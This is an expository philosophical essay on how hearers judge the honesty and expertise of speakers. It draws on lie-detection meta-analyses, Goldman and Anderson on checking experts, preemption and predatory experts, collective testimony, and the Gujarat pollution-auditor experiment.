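*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 studies, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical study, about 40 judges, usually college students, watched or listened to 16 strangers and decided whether each was telling the truth. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and usually half of the statements were lies. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges knew the speakers, had training or could use aids such as a polygraph.

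The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Group averages ranged from 31 to 73 per cent, but much of this spread was chance. Once Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance, the standard deviation between groups was only about 4.5 percentage points.

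Bond and DePaulo calculate that truths seemed more honest to the judges than lies did, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. But a difference of that size may still be of little use to a hearer who has to decide about one speaker.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies with 16,537 subjects and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than other people. Subjects who were confident in their judgments were no more accurate than those who were hesitant, so a hearer can't use her own certainty as a guide.

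People may be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few good ones. There is evidence for both. According to Levine (2018), people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact, which is a poor guide. But of 158 possible cues psychologists have examined, most had no connection with lying and the rest generally had a weak one. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared the two explanations in four meta-analyses and concluded that the weakness of the cues is the main problem. Teaching people better cues would therefore achieve little.

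They also found that judges were much more likely to call a speaker a liar if he seemed incompetent, with a correlation of 0.59. A mimic who successfully feigns competence will therefore tend to look honest. In a further analysis, reported by Science News in *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that people believe liars who look credible more often than truth-tellers who don't, which puts an honest but nervous expert at a disadvantage against a relaxed fraud.

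### Does this refute the duty to monitor?

The philosophers Joseph Shieber and Kourken Michaelian think these results undermine Elizabeth Fricker's position. If hearers are justified only when they can pick out unreliable speakers, and they do this barely better than chance, then they are justified in believing very little of what they hear. Since that is implausible, Shieber and Michaelian conclude that we should drop the requirement. Michaelian adds that a hearer who monitors badly is no better off than one who believes everybody, since both will do well among honest people and badly among liars.

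Suppose a hearer meets 1,000 strangers, of whom 100 are lying. If she believes them all, 10 per cent of her new beliefs will be false. If she judges them by their manner, as accurately as the people in the experiments did, she will believe 549 honest speakers and 53 liars. About 9 per cent of her new beliefs will then be false, which is only slightly better, and she will have disbelieved 351 people who were telling the truth.

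The experiments count against Elizabeth Fricker's claim that insincerity usually shows. The speakers were ordinary people, not expert liars, and more than half of their lies succeeded. But her requirement was that the hearer would notice signs of unreliability *if there were any*, and a hearer can meet it even when there are none. She also based the default assumption of sincerity on the fact that nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere. This can be true because most people are honest most of the time, even if hearers are bad at detecting lies. So the experiments don't refute her requirement, but when the speaker's manner is the only evidence, meeting it gives the hearer little protection.

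In *Unreliable Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker argues that the experiments were a poor test of everyday judgement. She imagines researchers who lead people through a building full of holograms and trick mirrors, and conclude from their many mistakes that eyesight is unreliable. In ordinary life, a hearer can ask whether a speaker has a motive to lie, whether he has lied before and whether people in his position usually tell the truth about such things, rather than judging only from a minute of a stranger's behaviour. A hearer who has doubts can also give what he says less weight, whereas many of the experiments made people choose between "truth" and "lie".

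This is a fair reply to Shieber, but it doesn't show that everyday monitoring works, and Elizabeth Fricker says the question remains open. If hearers turned out to fail often, she would keep the standard and want them to become more suspicious, or institutions to punish false testimony more effectively.

Shieber also cites studies of how people judge competence, which found that people believe someone dressed as a doctor on medical questions and obey someone in a guard's uniform more readily than someone in work clothes. He takes this as bad news, but Elizabeth Fricker thinks it is sensible to rely on such signs. She finds marmalade in a supermarket by looking for jars labelled "marmalade", and she trusts a man in oily overalls with a spanner about her car. This method works when most labels are accurate, and she concedes that it would fail if medical schools produced incompetent doctors.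 It would also fail against an individual mimic in an otherwise honest world, because he dresses to exploit it.

### Epistemic vigilance

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their colleagues use the term *epistemic vigilance* for the mental abilities that protect people from misinformation. On their account, hearers compare what they are told with what they already believe, and they keep track of who has been right before, who has an interest in misleading them and what other people think of the speaker. The speaker's manner plays a small part. If they are right, the experiments removed most of the evidence that hearers are good at using.

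Even small children keep track of how accurate informants have been. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Harris and others, preschool children heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another get them wrong. When the adults then gave different names to an object the children had never seen, the children generally preferred the name the accurate adult had used.

Michaelian answers that most testimony is true because most speakers are honest, not because hearers are vigilant. Sperber replied in 2013 that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant, since people who are caught lying lose others' trust. It is hard to tell who is right by observing that most people in a community tell the truth, because both would expect that. Fearon's model of mimicry supports Sperber insofar as it shows that occasional checks can deter many fakes. But people may also be honest out of conscience,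 in which case they would tell the truth even if nobody checked.

A mimic can exploit weak points in both kinds of vigilance. A hearer can compare a statement with her other beliefs only if she has some on the subject, and a patient may have none about the causes of chest pain. This check can also favor a mimic who tells people what they already think over an honest expert, who may have to tell them something surprising. A reputation is harder to invent, but a fraud can build one by being right about easy questions first, as the accurate adult did with the children. Stéphane Bourgoin's reputation helped protect him for decades, because each journalist could point to all the others who had interviewed him.

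### Three conditions for detection

A hearer can detect a feigned sign, other than by luck, only if three conditions hold:

1. *Access*: she can obtain some evidence that varies with how reliable the speaker is.
2. *Independence*: the speaker does not control that evidence.
3. *Interpretation*: she can tell what the evidence indicates.

Cyril has access to Maud's manner and knows how to read it, but Maud controls it. If her office keeps a log of who enters and leaves, the log varies with whether she is telling the truth and she can't alter it, but Cyril has never seen it. The third condition, knowing how to read the sign, can fail even when the others hold. A hospital may publish the death rate of each surgeon's patients, which the surgeons can't falsify. But if the best surgeons take the most dangerous cases, their death rates may be high, and a patient who doesn't know the reason may avoid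 them when she should choose them.

A speaker controls a piece of evidence, in the sense meant here, if he can make it look favourable *whether or not* he is reliable. Choosing to display it is not enough, since speakers choose most of the signs they display, including genuine degrees. A speaker has complete control over a forged diploma, very little over a genuine one, and as much over his tone of voice as his talent allows. The more control he has over a piece of evidence, the less a hearer can learn from it.

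Most of the lie-detection studies did not meet the second condition. The judges could not ask the speaker's friends, look at records or wait to see what happened. They had only his behaviour and his story, and he was producing both. An accuracy of 54 per cent is about what one would expect if ordinary people control their behaviour and their stories well but not perfectly.

Hearers may also fail to use evidence that meets all three conditions. Even if Cyril could get the log by ringing the office, he has no reason to ring, and asking his wife to prove where she was would itself damage the marriage. In Fearon's terms, checking is burdensome and the suspected share of mimics is tiny. Maud's long record of honesty was genuine, and it now makes Cyril less likely to check her lies.

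### Judging speakers online

Hearers seldom judge claims alone. People who come across a dubious claim question it and warn others, so fewer bad claims reach later hearers. Goldberg calls this *distributed credibility monitoring*. He imagines two equally careful people, one with knowledgeable, outspoken neighbours and the other with lazy, uncritical ones. The first will end up with more true beliefs, although she is no better at judging speakers.

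Klijnman calls it *public credibility dysfunction* when this shared monitoring has broken down so badly that people can't rely on it to decide whom to trust. She argues that social media contribute to this breakdown in several ways, each affecting at least one of the three conditions.

To judge a speaker by his record, a hearer needs to know what the speaker has claimed. Someone who shares an article may believe it, or he may be mocking it, drawing attention to it or hoping for likes. The philosopher Regina Rini calls this "bent testimony". If the article is false, his followers can't tell whether to count it against him, even though they can see everything he has posted.

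Other people's agreement is good evidence only if they reached their opinions independently. Ten friends who each looked into a claim provide much more support for it than ten who copied it from one another, but online the two groups may look the same. A speaker can also use automated accounts to make his claims look popular, and he then controls the evidence of agreement. Klijnman notes that such accounts did little to spread false news in some studies, so this may be a smaller problem than it appears.

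Klijnman also discusses echo chambers, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes from epistemic bubbles. People in a bubble don't hear other views, and may change their minds when they do. Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders, so when an outsider exposes one of their leaders as a fraud, they take the exposure as further proof that outsiders are malicious. They misread evidence that has reached them and that the leader doesn't control.

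The internet also makes some checks much easier. A patient can now look up a doctor in an official register in a minute. Klijnman agrees that expert testimony is now instantly available to most people. She identifies ways that monitoring can fail, but doesn't try to measure how many readers end up in Robin's position.

One of these failures can reinforce itself. People who expect others to filter out ridiculous stories may give some credit to any story that is still circulating. They then pass it on without checking it, so the next readers see a story that has survived even longer.

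## How a layperson can check an expert

In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a man pretending to be one. Another doctor could question both men about medicine, but a patient who knows no medicine couldn't judge their answers, just as Craig's villager couldn't check who was right about the tiger. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up a modern form of the problem, in which a layperson has to decide which of two supposed experts to believe when they contradict each other.

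John Hardwig argued that laypeople can only trust experts blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can have his own reasons to think one expert's reasons are better than another's. A juror who didn't see the crime can still find out which witness was at the scene and which has poor eyesight. Goldman lists five sources of evidence about experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, their interests, and their past records. Someone feigning reliability can fake all five, but some are much harder to fake than others.

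### Arguments

When two experts argue, a layperson can't check most of what they say, because he may not understand the evidence or may be unable to tell how strongly it supports the conclusion. But he can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, even if the layperson can't tell whether any of the answers is right.

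A mimic therefore needs answers, but they don't have to be good ones. Goldman admits that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that a person's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for a convincing one, as they do in some legal systems. Learning to debate takes time, but a mimic has to learn only once and can then use the skill on any subject. An opponent who knows the field makes this harder, but only if the audience can tell when the mimic has dodged a question.

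### Agreement

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that when two experts disagree and most other experts side with one of them, that agreement may give a layperson no further reason to believe the favored expert.

Let *H* be the claim that a patient's chest pain is a strained muscle, and suppose that Dr X believes it. Her opinion supports *H* to the extent that she is more likely to hold it if *H* is true than if *H* is false. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the strength of the support is

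P(X believes *H* | *H* is true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* is false)

Now Dr Y agrees with her. To get the support from both opinions together, the patient multiplies this ratio by a second one:

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, both of these probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no support for the claim, even though he is exactly as reliable as X. The second ratio is also 1 if he agrees with her in 80 per cent of the cases where she is right and 80 per cent of the cases where she is wrong. Goldman calls someone like this a non-discriminating reflector.

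Suppose a doctor, X, diagnoses a strained muscle in 80 per cent of the patients who have one and in 20 per cent of those who don't. Her diagnosis is then four times as likely if a patient has a strain as if he doesn't, so a patient who thought the two possibilities equally likely should become 80 per cent confident that he has one. If a hundred people who repeat whatever X says agree with her, his confidence should stay at 80 per cent. If a second doctor, as accurate as X, examines him without knowing her opinion and makes the same diagnosis, the two diagnoses together are 16 times as likely if he has a strain, and his confidence should rise to 94 per cent.

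Y's agreement can also count as evidence if he starts from X's opinion but thinks about it critically. He might listen to her reasons, look for objections she missed, and find that those objections fail. He would then have had a chance to notice if she was wrong.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a hearer may assume experts are independent unless he has reason to doubt it. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. He concludes that a small group of reliable and independent experts may outweigh a larger group that follows a few leaders.

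Nguyen observes in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that counting experts also helps only someone who already knows who the experts are. The calculation, too, requires knowing how reliable X is. If the patient knows nothing about X, but Y has watched her work for years and now follows her without question, his deference is some evidence that she is good, though it isn't a second opinion about the pain.

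A mimic can easily produce agreement, because the people who agree with him needn't know anything. He can gather followers, found a society and give it an official-sounding name. Independent agreement is harder to produce, because he would have to bribe or fool people who might otherwise contradict him, and any of them could expose him.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement. Examiners pass a student when she has mastered the methods and facts they accept, so her degree is evidence of competence only if the examiners are competent. He mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but scientifically doubtful expertise.

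An impostor can't get a genuine medical degree without learning medicine. A forged one is easy to get, but a patient can discover the forgery by checking a register. It may be safer for the impostor to get a real certificate from an organisation that demands very little, especially if it depends on his fees. The patient can confirm that the certificate is real, but then has to judge whether the organisation's standards are reliable, just as he first had to judge whether the practitioner was.

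Evidence about an expert's interests is often easier to get. If only one of two experts has a reason to lie, a layperson with no further evidence should trust the other. Interests can also distort sincere opinions. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

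Bias may not explain all of the difference, since companies may pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Still, a reader learns little when a company-funded study avoids an unfavourable conclusion, because 95 per cent of such studies do. He learns more from an unfavourable one, much as Elgin's inquirer learns from a nurse who takes a risk by contradicting a physician.

An expert can look disinterested by keeping quiet about who pays her, which is risky only if disclosure rules or inquisitive journalists make it so. Laypeople will find it even harder to detect an interest that a whole field shares. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. In that case, the other experts a layperson consults will have the same bias.

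### Records that anyone can check

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Laypeople can use it even if they couldn't judge the expert's answers when she gave them, because a question that only experts can answer today may become one that anybody can answer. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. When he was writing in 2000, a layperson could only guess whether this was true, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens.

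A layperson can also check an expert by seeing whether a repair works. A driver may have no idea why her car won't start, but she can see that it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. If he repeatedly succeeds where untrained people fail, she can infer that he knows something they don't, even if she never learns what it is.

A record of this kind is the hardest of the five sources to fake, because the speaker doesn't control the outcome. Guessing is also unlikely to work when there are many possible answers. Suppose a town will see exactly one eclipse in each of the next two decades. Someone who picks a day at random from each decade has about one chance in 13 million of getting both right. Goldman makes the same point about a doctor who has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines. The only dependable way for a mimic to get a long series of such answers right may be to learn the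 subject, which would make his expertise real.

But he could copy the dates from an astronomer's almanac. He would then be reliable only on the questions the almanac answers, like the impostor who memorised a textbook.

Laypeople often can't find out an expert's track record. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses. But the few track records that laypeople can check may give them reason to trust many more experts, because people with proven expertise train others and can recommend them.

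### How people fake records

Checking an expert's record assumes that the layperson sees all of it. Suppose a swindler writes to 6,400 people, telling half of them that a share will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. A week later he writes only to the 3,200 who received the correct prediction, and divides them in the same way. After six weeks, 100 people have received six correct predictions in a row, which a guesser would manage only one time in 64. The swindler has sent 12,600 letters. At £1 a letter, he makes a profit if 13 of the 100 pay £1,000 each for the next prediction.

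Each of the hundred recipients has good evidence by ordinary standards, since the predictions were precise and arrived in advance. But they have not seen the letters that went to the other 6,300 people. A pundit who makes dozens of forecasts a year and reminds the public only of the correct ones gets the same effect with less effort.

A speaker can also predict what was likely to happen anyway. In a town where it rains one day in twenty, someone who forecasts a dry day every morning will be right 95 per cent of the time. Vague predictions are even safer, since "Difficult times lie ahead for the banks" will fit almost any year if hearers are generous about what counts as difficult. If such predictions come true 99 per cent of the time when experts make them and 95 per cent of the time when anyone else does, a hearer who gave the speaker a 50 per cent chance of being an expert should raise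 it to only 51 per cent when the prediction comes true. He would do better to ask beforehand what would show that the prediction was wrong.

Cures are similarly hard to judge. Goldman specifies that the patient or machine should recover faster than it would have without treatment. A healer who treats only colds will have an excellent record even if the treatment does nothing, because people get over colds by themselves.

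Finally, a speaker can feign reliability by setting the test himself. Nguyen says that anyone can test a supposed expert at throwing axes by handing him an axe and pointing to a distant target. The doubter must choose the target before the throw, because a thrower who names it after the axe lands can always claim a hit. Similarly, a fraud who has memorised only five bushes can impress a village by showing people just those five, but the trick fails if somebody else chooses the bushes. The swindler's letters also fail if somebody else keeps copies of them all.

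### Good and bad standards for choosing experts

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful about laypeople than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily judge which scientists to believe about global warming. They first check qualifications, ranking active researchers in the field above people with doctorates in other subjects, and researchers whose work others build on highest. Next they look for dishonesty, such as plagiarism, and for irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or ignoring objections. Then they check whether the scientists who pass these tests agree. If there is no consensus yet, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement.

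Her method works well for global warming, because leading scientific bodies have published statements on it that anyone can read. It would be much harder to apply to a new vaccine during an epidemic, when a layperson might have to find the relevant journals and interpret a few conflicting articles. Even on global warming, Anderson notes a gap between American public opinion and the scientific consensus, so people may not check an expert's claims even when checking is easy.

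Some of Anderson's checks are also easy to pass dishonestly. In one of her examples, a man who denies evolution insists that there are no fossils intermediate between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the man simply repeats his claim. Any layperson can see that he hasn't answered. But if he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have seemed to answer, and a layperson who didn't know that they were mammals could not have faulted his made-up reply.

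Another weakness of ranking experts by doctorates, journals and citations is that homeopaths could award one another doctorates, run their own journals and cite each other's articles. A layperson needs some reason from outside a field to think that its rankings reflect knowledge. Nguyen, for example, trusts aeronautical engineers, and the licences they give one another, because planes rarely crash. He can't test particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors work.

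Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if outsiders can't test its experts, either directly or through a linked field. He thinks morality and art are the most likely examples. Michael Cholbi had argued that moral experts are useless, because only other experts could recognise them and experts don't need advice. Nguyen replies that most people who want moral advice already know something about morality. For example, if a friend keeps raising considerations that a woman had missed but accepts after thinking about them, she has reason to think her friend's judgement is better than her own.

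A layperson who assesses an adviser's judgement is still using her own. Suppose that she is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions, and that she can choose between an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time and one who is right 10 per cent of the time. If they all make their mistakes independently, she will agree with the good adviser on 66 per cent of questions and with the bad one on 34 per cent, so she will probably choose the good adviser and improve. If she is right only 30 per cent of the time, the figures are reversed, and she will probably choose the bad adviser and get worse.

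Nguyen calls this second outcome a *runaway echo chamber*. The people in it may be neither lazy nor dishonest, yet checking their views with advisers they trust will only make them more confident. He considers whether they could escape by listening to everyone equally. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, this worked only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

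Anderson and Nguyen disagree less than they seem to, because Nguyen thinks outsiders can test some claims about the climate. Anderson's method is most doubtful in fields that are harder for outsiders to check than climate science but easier than morality. Nguyen suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was one of these, and so hard to check that for a time it was almost an island. A mimic can profit in such a field if he is paid years before anyone sees the results.

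### When an expert says something absurd

After choosing an expert, a layperson may hear her say something that seems obviously false. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann discusses a doctor who tells her patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Most people would say he should stop trusting her. Grundmann agrees that the patient usually can, but denies that the absurdity of the advice is itself a good reason to.

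Grundmann defends *preemption*, the view that an expert's judgement replaces a layperson's own reasons on the subject. The expert has presumably already considered those reasons and weighed them better than the layperson could. Grundmann compares the layperson to someone who sees a red object and then learns that a red light is shining on it. However red the object looks, its appearance is no longer evidence of its colour, and it can't show that the person was misinformed about the light.

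True expert judgements can seem absurd too. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers to let her switch to the remaining door. In studies, about 85 per cent of people don't switch, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

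Grundmann therefore tells laypeople to look for evidence from outside the expert's field. They may learn that other experts disagree with her, that she has contradicted herself, or that her claim conflicts with another discipline. The patient can reject the 4,000 pills because he would have heard about such prescriptions if doctors gave them.

Bayes' rule supports Grundmann on this point. Suppose one doctor in a hundred is an impostor, and impostors would give this advice to one patient in a thousand but real doctors to only one in a million. A patient who hears it should be about 91 per cent sure that the doctor is an impostor. In the Monty Hall puzzle, however, the strange answer is evidence of expertise, because mathematicians give it more often than other people do. How strange an answer feels matters less than how often real experts give it, and laypeople usually have to learn that frequency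 from others.

Some laypeople have only one expert to learn from. Grundmann accepts that it might be rational for a patient in an isolated community, with no other source of medical information, to follow the doctor's prescription. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that outside evidence will generally be available in a badly corrupted society, where the leaders may make no logical mistakes, face no rival authorities, and make claims that don't conflict with any other discipline. Jäger thinks laypeople should often give an expert's view special weight without setting aside all their own reasons.

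That is better advice for anyone who may be dealing with a mimic. Grundmann assumes that the layperson has strong grounds for thinking the speaker is an expert. He concedes that if those grounds are weak, the layperson may be able to reject an outrageous claim simply because it is outrageous. The grounds will often be weak where mimics can easily fake the signs of expertise.

### Experts who exploit deference

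*False Authorities* (Jäger, 2024) discusses sincere quacks, knowing charlatans, and predatory experts. Predatory experts are competent but feign honesty and use their position as cover for abuse, so a record of correct diagnoses doesn't protect anyone against them.

Lackey (2021) argues in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* that predatory experts are a serious problem for preemption. One of her cases is an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted thousands of patients over thirty years. Suppose a doctor like this tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice. If his word replaces her own reasons on medical matters, as preemption requires, it seems she ought to believe him.

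Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a limited version of preemption against this objection. He points out that a layperson should defer to what an expert believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is saying. If the doctor has already begun to behave improperly, the patient has good reason to doubt his sincerity. She can also reason, without any medical knowledge, that he would call the procedure standard whether or not he was assaulting her. Hexsel sums this up as "But he would say that anyway!" Like a reflector's agreement, the doctor's assurance is no evidence for the claim, because it is just as likely if the claim is false.

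Hexsel's reply removes the supposed duty to believe the doctor, but it gives the patient little practical protection. An honest doctor would offer the same assurance before a proper but unfamiliar examination, so she learns only to disregard the assurance. To find out whether her doctor is honest, she needs evidence he doesn't control, such as a published description of the examination or another doctor's opinion. Hexsel thinks an average person could go through the reasoning intuitively in seconds. But the gynaecologist went on for thirty years, which suggests that the reasoning failed to protect a great many patients, though some may have recognised the deception and not been believed.

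## When the speaker is an organisation

A patient who looks up how a doctor should carry out an examination will probably find a description from a hospital or a medical association. Committees, companies and government departments regularly tell people things too. Someone deciding whether to believe an organisation has to ask whether it is competent and honest, as with any speaker, but also what it would mean for a body with hundreds of members to be honest.

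### Being told and finding out

Miranda Fricker begins by distinguishing a good informant, who can betray people's trust, from a mere source of information, such as Kant when his neighbours used him as a clock. Annette Baier explained the difference by saying that trust depends on goodwill, but Richard Holton found counterexamples. A separated couple with hardly any goodwill left may still trust each other with the children, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Fricker therefore suggests that trusting someone means relying on her to act competently and for the right sorts of reasons.

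One of those reasons may be that somebody is trusting her. If a woman promises a man that she will feed his cat and then doesn't, she betrays him. His friend, who also assumed she would feed it, will think less of her, but she hasn't betrayed the friend, because she promised him nothing. Fricker thinks telling works the same way. In an example she takes from Jennifer Lackey, Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair, and Earl overhears. If Ben is lying, he misleads both of them but betrays only Kate, because he asked only her to take his word, whereas Earl was using him as a source of information.

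Lackey doubts that this makes any difference to what Kate and Earl should believe. If they know the same things about Ben, they seem equally justified. Fricker accepts that they may be, but says that Kate has a different kind of reason, because Ben has taken responsibility for her belief. Fricker also concedes that Ben's assurance is worth nothing to Kate unless she already has grounds for trusting him. For example, a dentist who stops drilling to say that he is qualified will not reassure his patient.

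That concession limits what an assurance can do against a mimic, who can give one as easily as anyone else. An assurance entitles the hearer to complain afterwards, but it doesn't help her tell beforehand whether the speaker is reliable.

### How a group can commit itself

A group can testify in Fricker's sense only if it can take responsibility for what its hearers believe. She uses Margaret Gilbert's notion of joint commitment to explain how it could. People are jointly committed to doing something when each has expressed willingness, perhaps tacitly, to do it together, and all of them know this. Suppose four villagers agree to move a fallen tree. If one of them walks off halfway, the others may rebuke her, because she has broken a commitment that belongs to all four.

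Fricker proposes that a group can testify if its members have jointly committed themselves to being trustworthy on the subject. Her example is a committee that a government appoints to tell the public about the health risks of certain food additives. The members make the commitment by taking the job. When they publish their report, they invite the public to take the committee's word. Six months later it turns out that some members accepted lavish hospitality from a company whose products they were examining, and then played down the risks. People who believed the report can say that the committee betrayed them.

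Some organisations provide information without inviting this kind of trust. Fricker imagines a company that collects news stories from other outlets and names the source of each. If it muddles the dates, it lets its readers down, but it never gave its own word that the stories were true. She puts Wikipedia in the same class. It has become more reliable, but she thinks its contributors have not jointly committed themselves to being trustworthy, so consulting it is more like using a very good instrument.

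Townsend (2020), in *Trust and commitment in collective testimony*, argues that Fricker has misunderstood both what a testifying group commits itself to and who makes the commitment. Joint commitment might also be the wrong way to explain a group's obligation to the public, because the members make that commitment to one another, while a corrupt committee betrays the public. If all the members agreed to stop caring whether their report was true, none of them could complain about the others, but the public would have more to complain about than before. Fricker accepts that a joint commitment is not, in the first instance, a commitment to outsiders, but she thinks it makes a group stable enough to commit itself to them as well. On this view, the committee takes on its obligation to the public by publishing, whatever its members have agreed among themselves.

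### Can a group feign credibility when no member means to?

A joint commitment is hard to feign. A man who makes a promise that he intends to break has still made a promise. Likewise, if expressing willingness is enough to create a joint commitment, a corrupt member who accepts a seat on the committee is as committed as anyone else, although he is feigning trustworthiness. A reader who knows that the committee has committed itself to honesty therefore still needs other evidence of whether it will keep that commitment, such as who employs the members and whether anyone checks what gifts they accept.

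If every member takes the hospitality and they agree to play down the risks, the committee feigns credibility just as a single liar does. If only two of the nine take it, the other seven sincerely believe the report. The report is still unreliable, so the committee is merely credible on these additives. The two corrupt members have feigned the committee's credibility and deceived their colleagues as well as the public.

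Now suppose that nobody takes any gifts. The toxicologist assumes that the statistician has checked the company's figures, the statistician assumes that the toxicologist has, and the chair signs a report saying that the committee examined the data. The committee is displaying a sign of competence that it lacks, but no member is pretending. Fricker assumes that groups can have beliefs and intentions of their own. Joint commitment doesn't support the further claim, which some philosophers would make, that a group can intend what no member intends. The members could be jointly committed to a pretence only if each had expressed willingness to take part, which requires knowing about it.

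A harder case is a company that, over ten years, keeps the safety report formats that stop customers asking questions and drops the ones that prompt awkward questions. Each manager chooses a format that seems to have been well received. The reports end up very reassuring but contain almost nothing that a customer could check. This is mimicry, like that of harmless snakes with a coral snake's rings, but it is not feigned credibility, because nobody is pretending. It becomes feigned credibility when a manager notices that the reports mislead people and keeps them for that reason.

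So a group cannot feign credibility unless somebody in it means to, but it can mislead people just as badly without feigning. The remedy depends on which has happened. Dismissing the two corrupt members might repair the committee, but dismissing a manager at the company would not change its habits.

### Who pays the auditor

Outsiders can seldom see how an organisation works, so they often rely on another organisation to inspect and certify it. Accountants examine companies' books, agencies rate their debts, and certifiers vouch for food, timber and flowers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in these markets the inspected firm usually chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor with a reputation for leniency will then attract customers.

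Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to find out what happens when someone other than the audited plant chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court required members of audit teams to have technical degrees, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

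But the plants hired the auditors and paid them too little for a proper audit. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while the researchers estimated that a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits at all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system.

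| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, without warning |

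In the second year the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Towards the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, whose auditors did not know this might happen.

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a false figure would look plausible. Only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings fell in that range, though they would have bunched there too if plants had been cutting their pollution only as far as the law required.

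Across all the pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system reported 84.5 per cent of readings as within the limit, when the true figure was 55.7 per cent. The gap of about 29 percentage points consists of false reports of compliance. The new system reduced it by 23 points, or about 80 per cent, so a regulator could learn much more from a pass. Even if auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, a pass in the ordinary system had at most a 66 per cent chance of being correct, not much better than the 56 per cent chance that any reading was within the limit. In the new system, that maximum rose to 92 per cent.

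Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution when they worked under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the new system had also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

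Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes supported one another. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no checks could have kept the extra money without auditing any better, and one who faced checks but still depended on the plant for next year's work would have had a reason to stay lenient. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39 per cent of auditors' readings for particles still fell just below the limit, against 14 per cent of the engineers'.

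The auditors who invented readings were pretending to have measured something, but they probably had little credibility. Before the experiment, the board, the plants and the auditors all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the board's staff hardly looked at them. Plants still bought audits because a plant that didn't submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. So a certificate can be worth faking even when nobody believes it, as long as a rule requires one. The honest auditors were the ones who lost credibility, since the board had no reason to read their reports more carefully than the rest.

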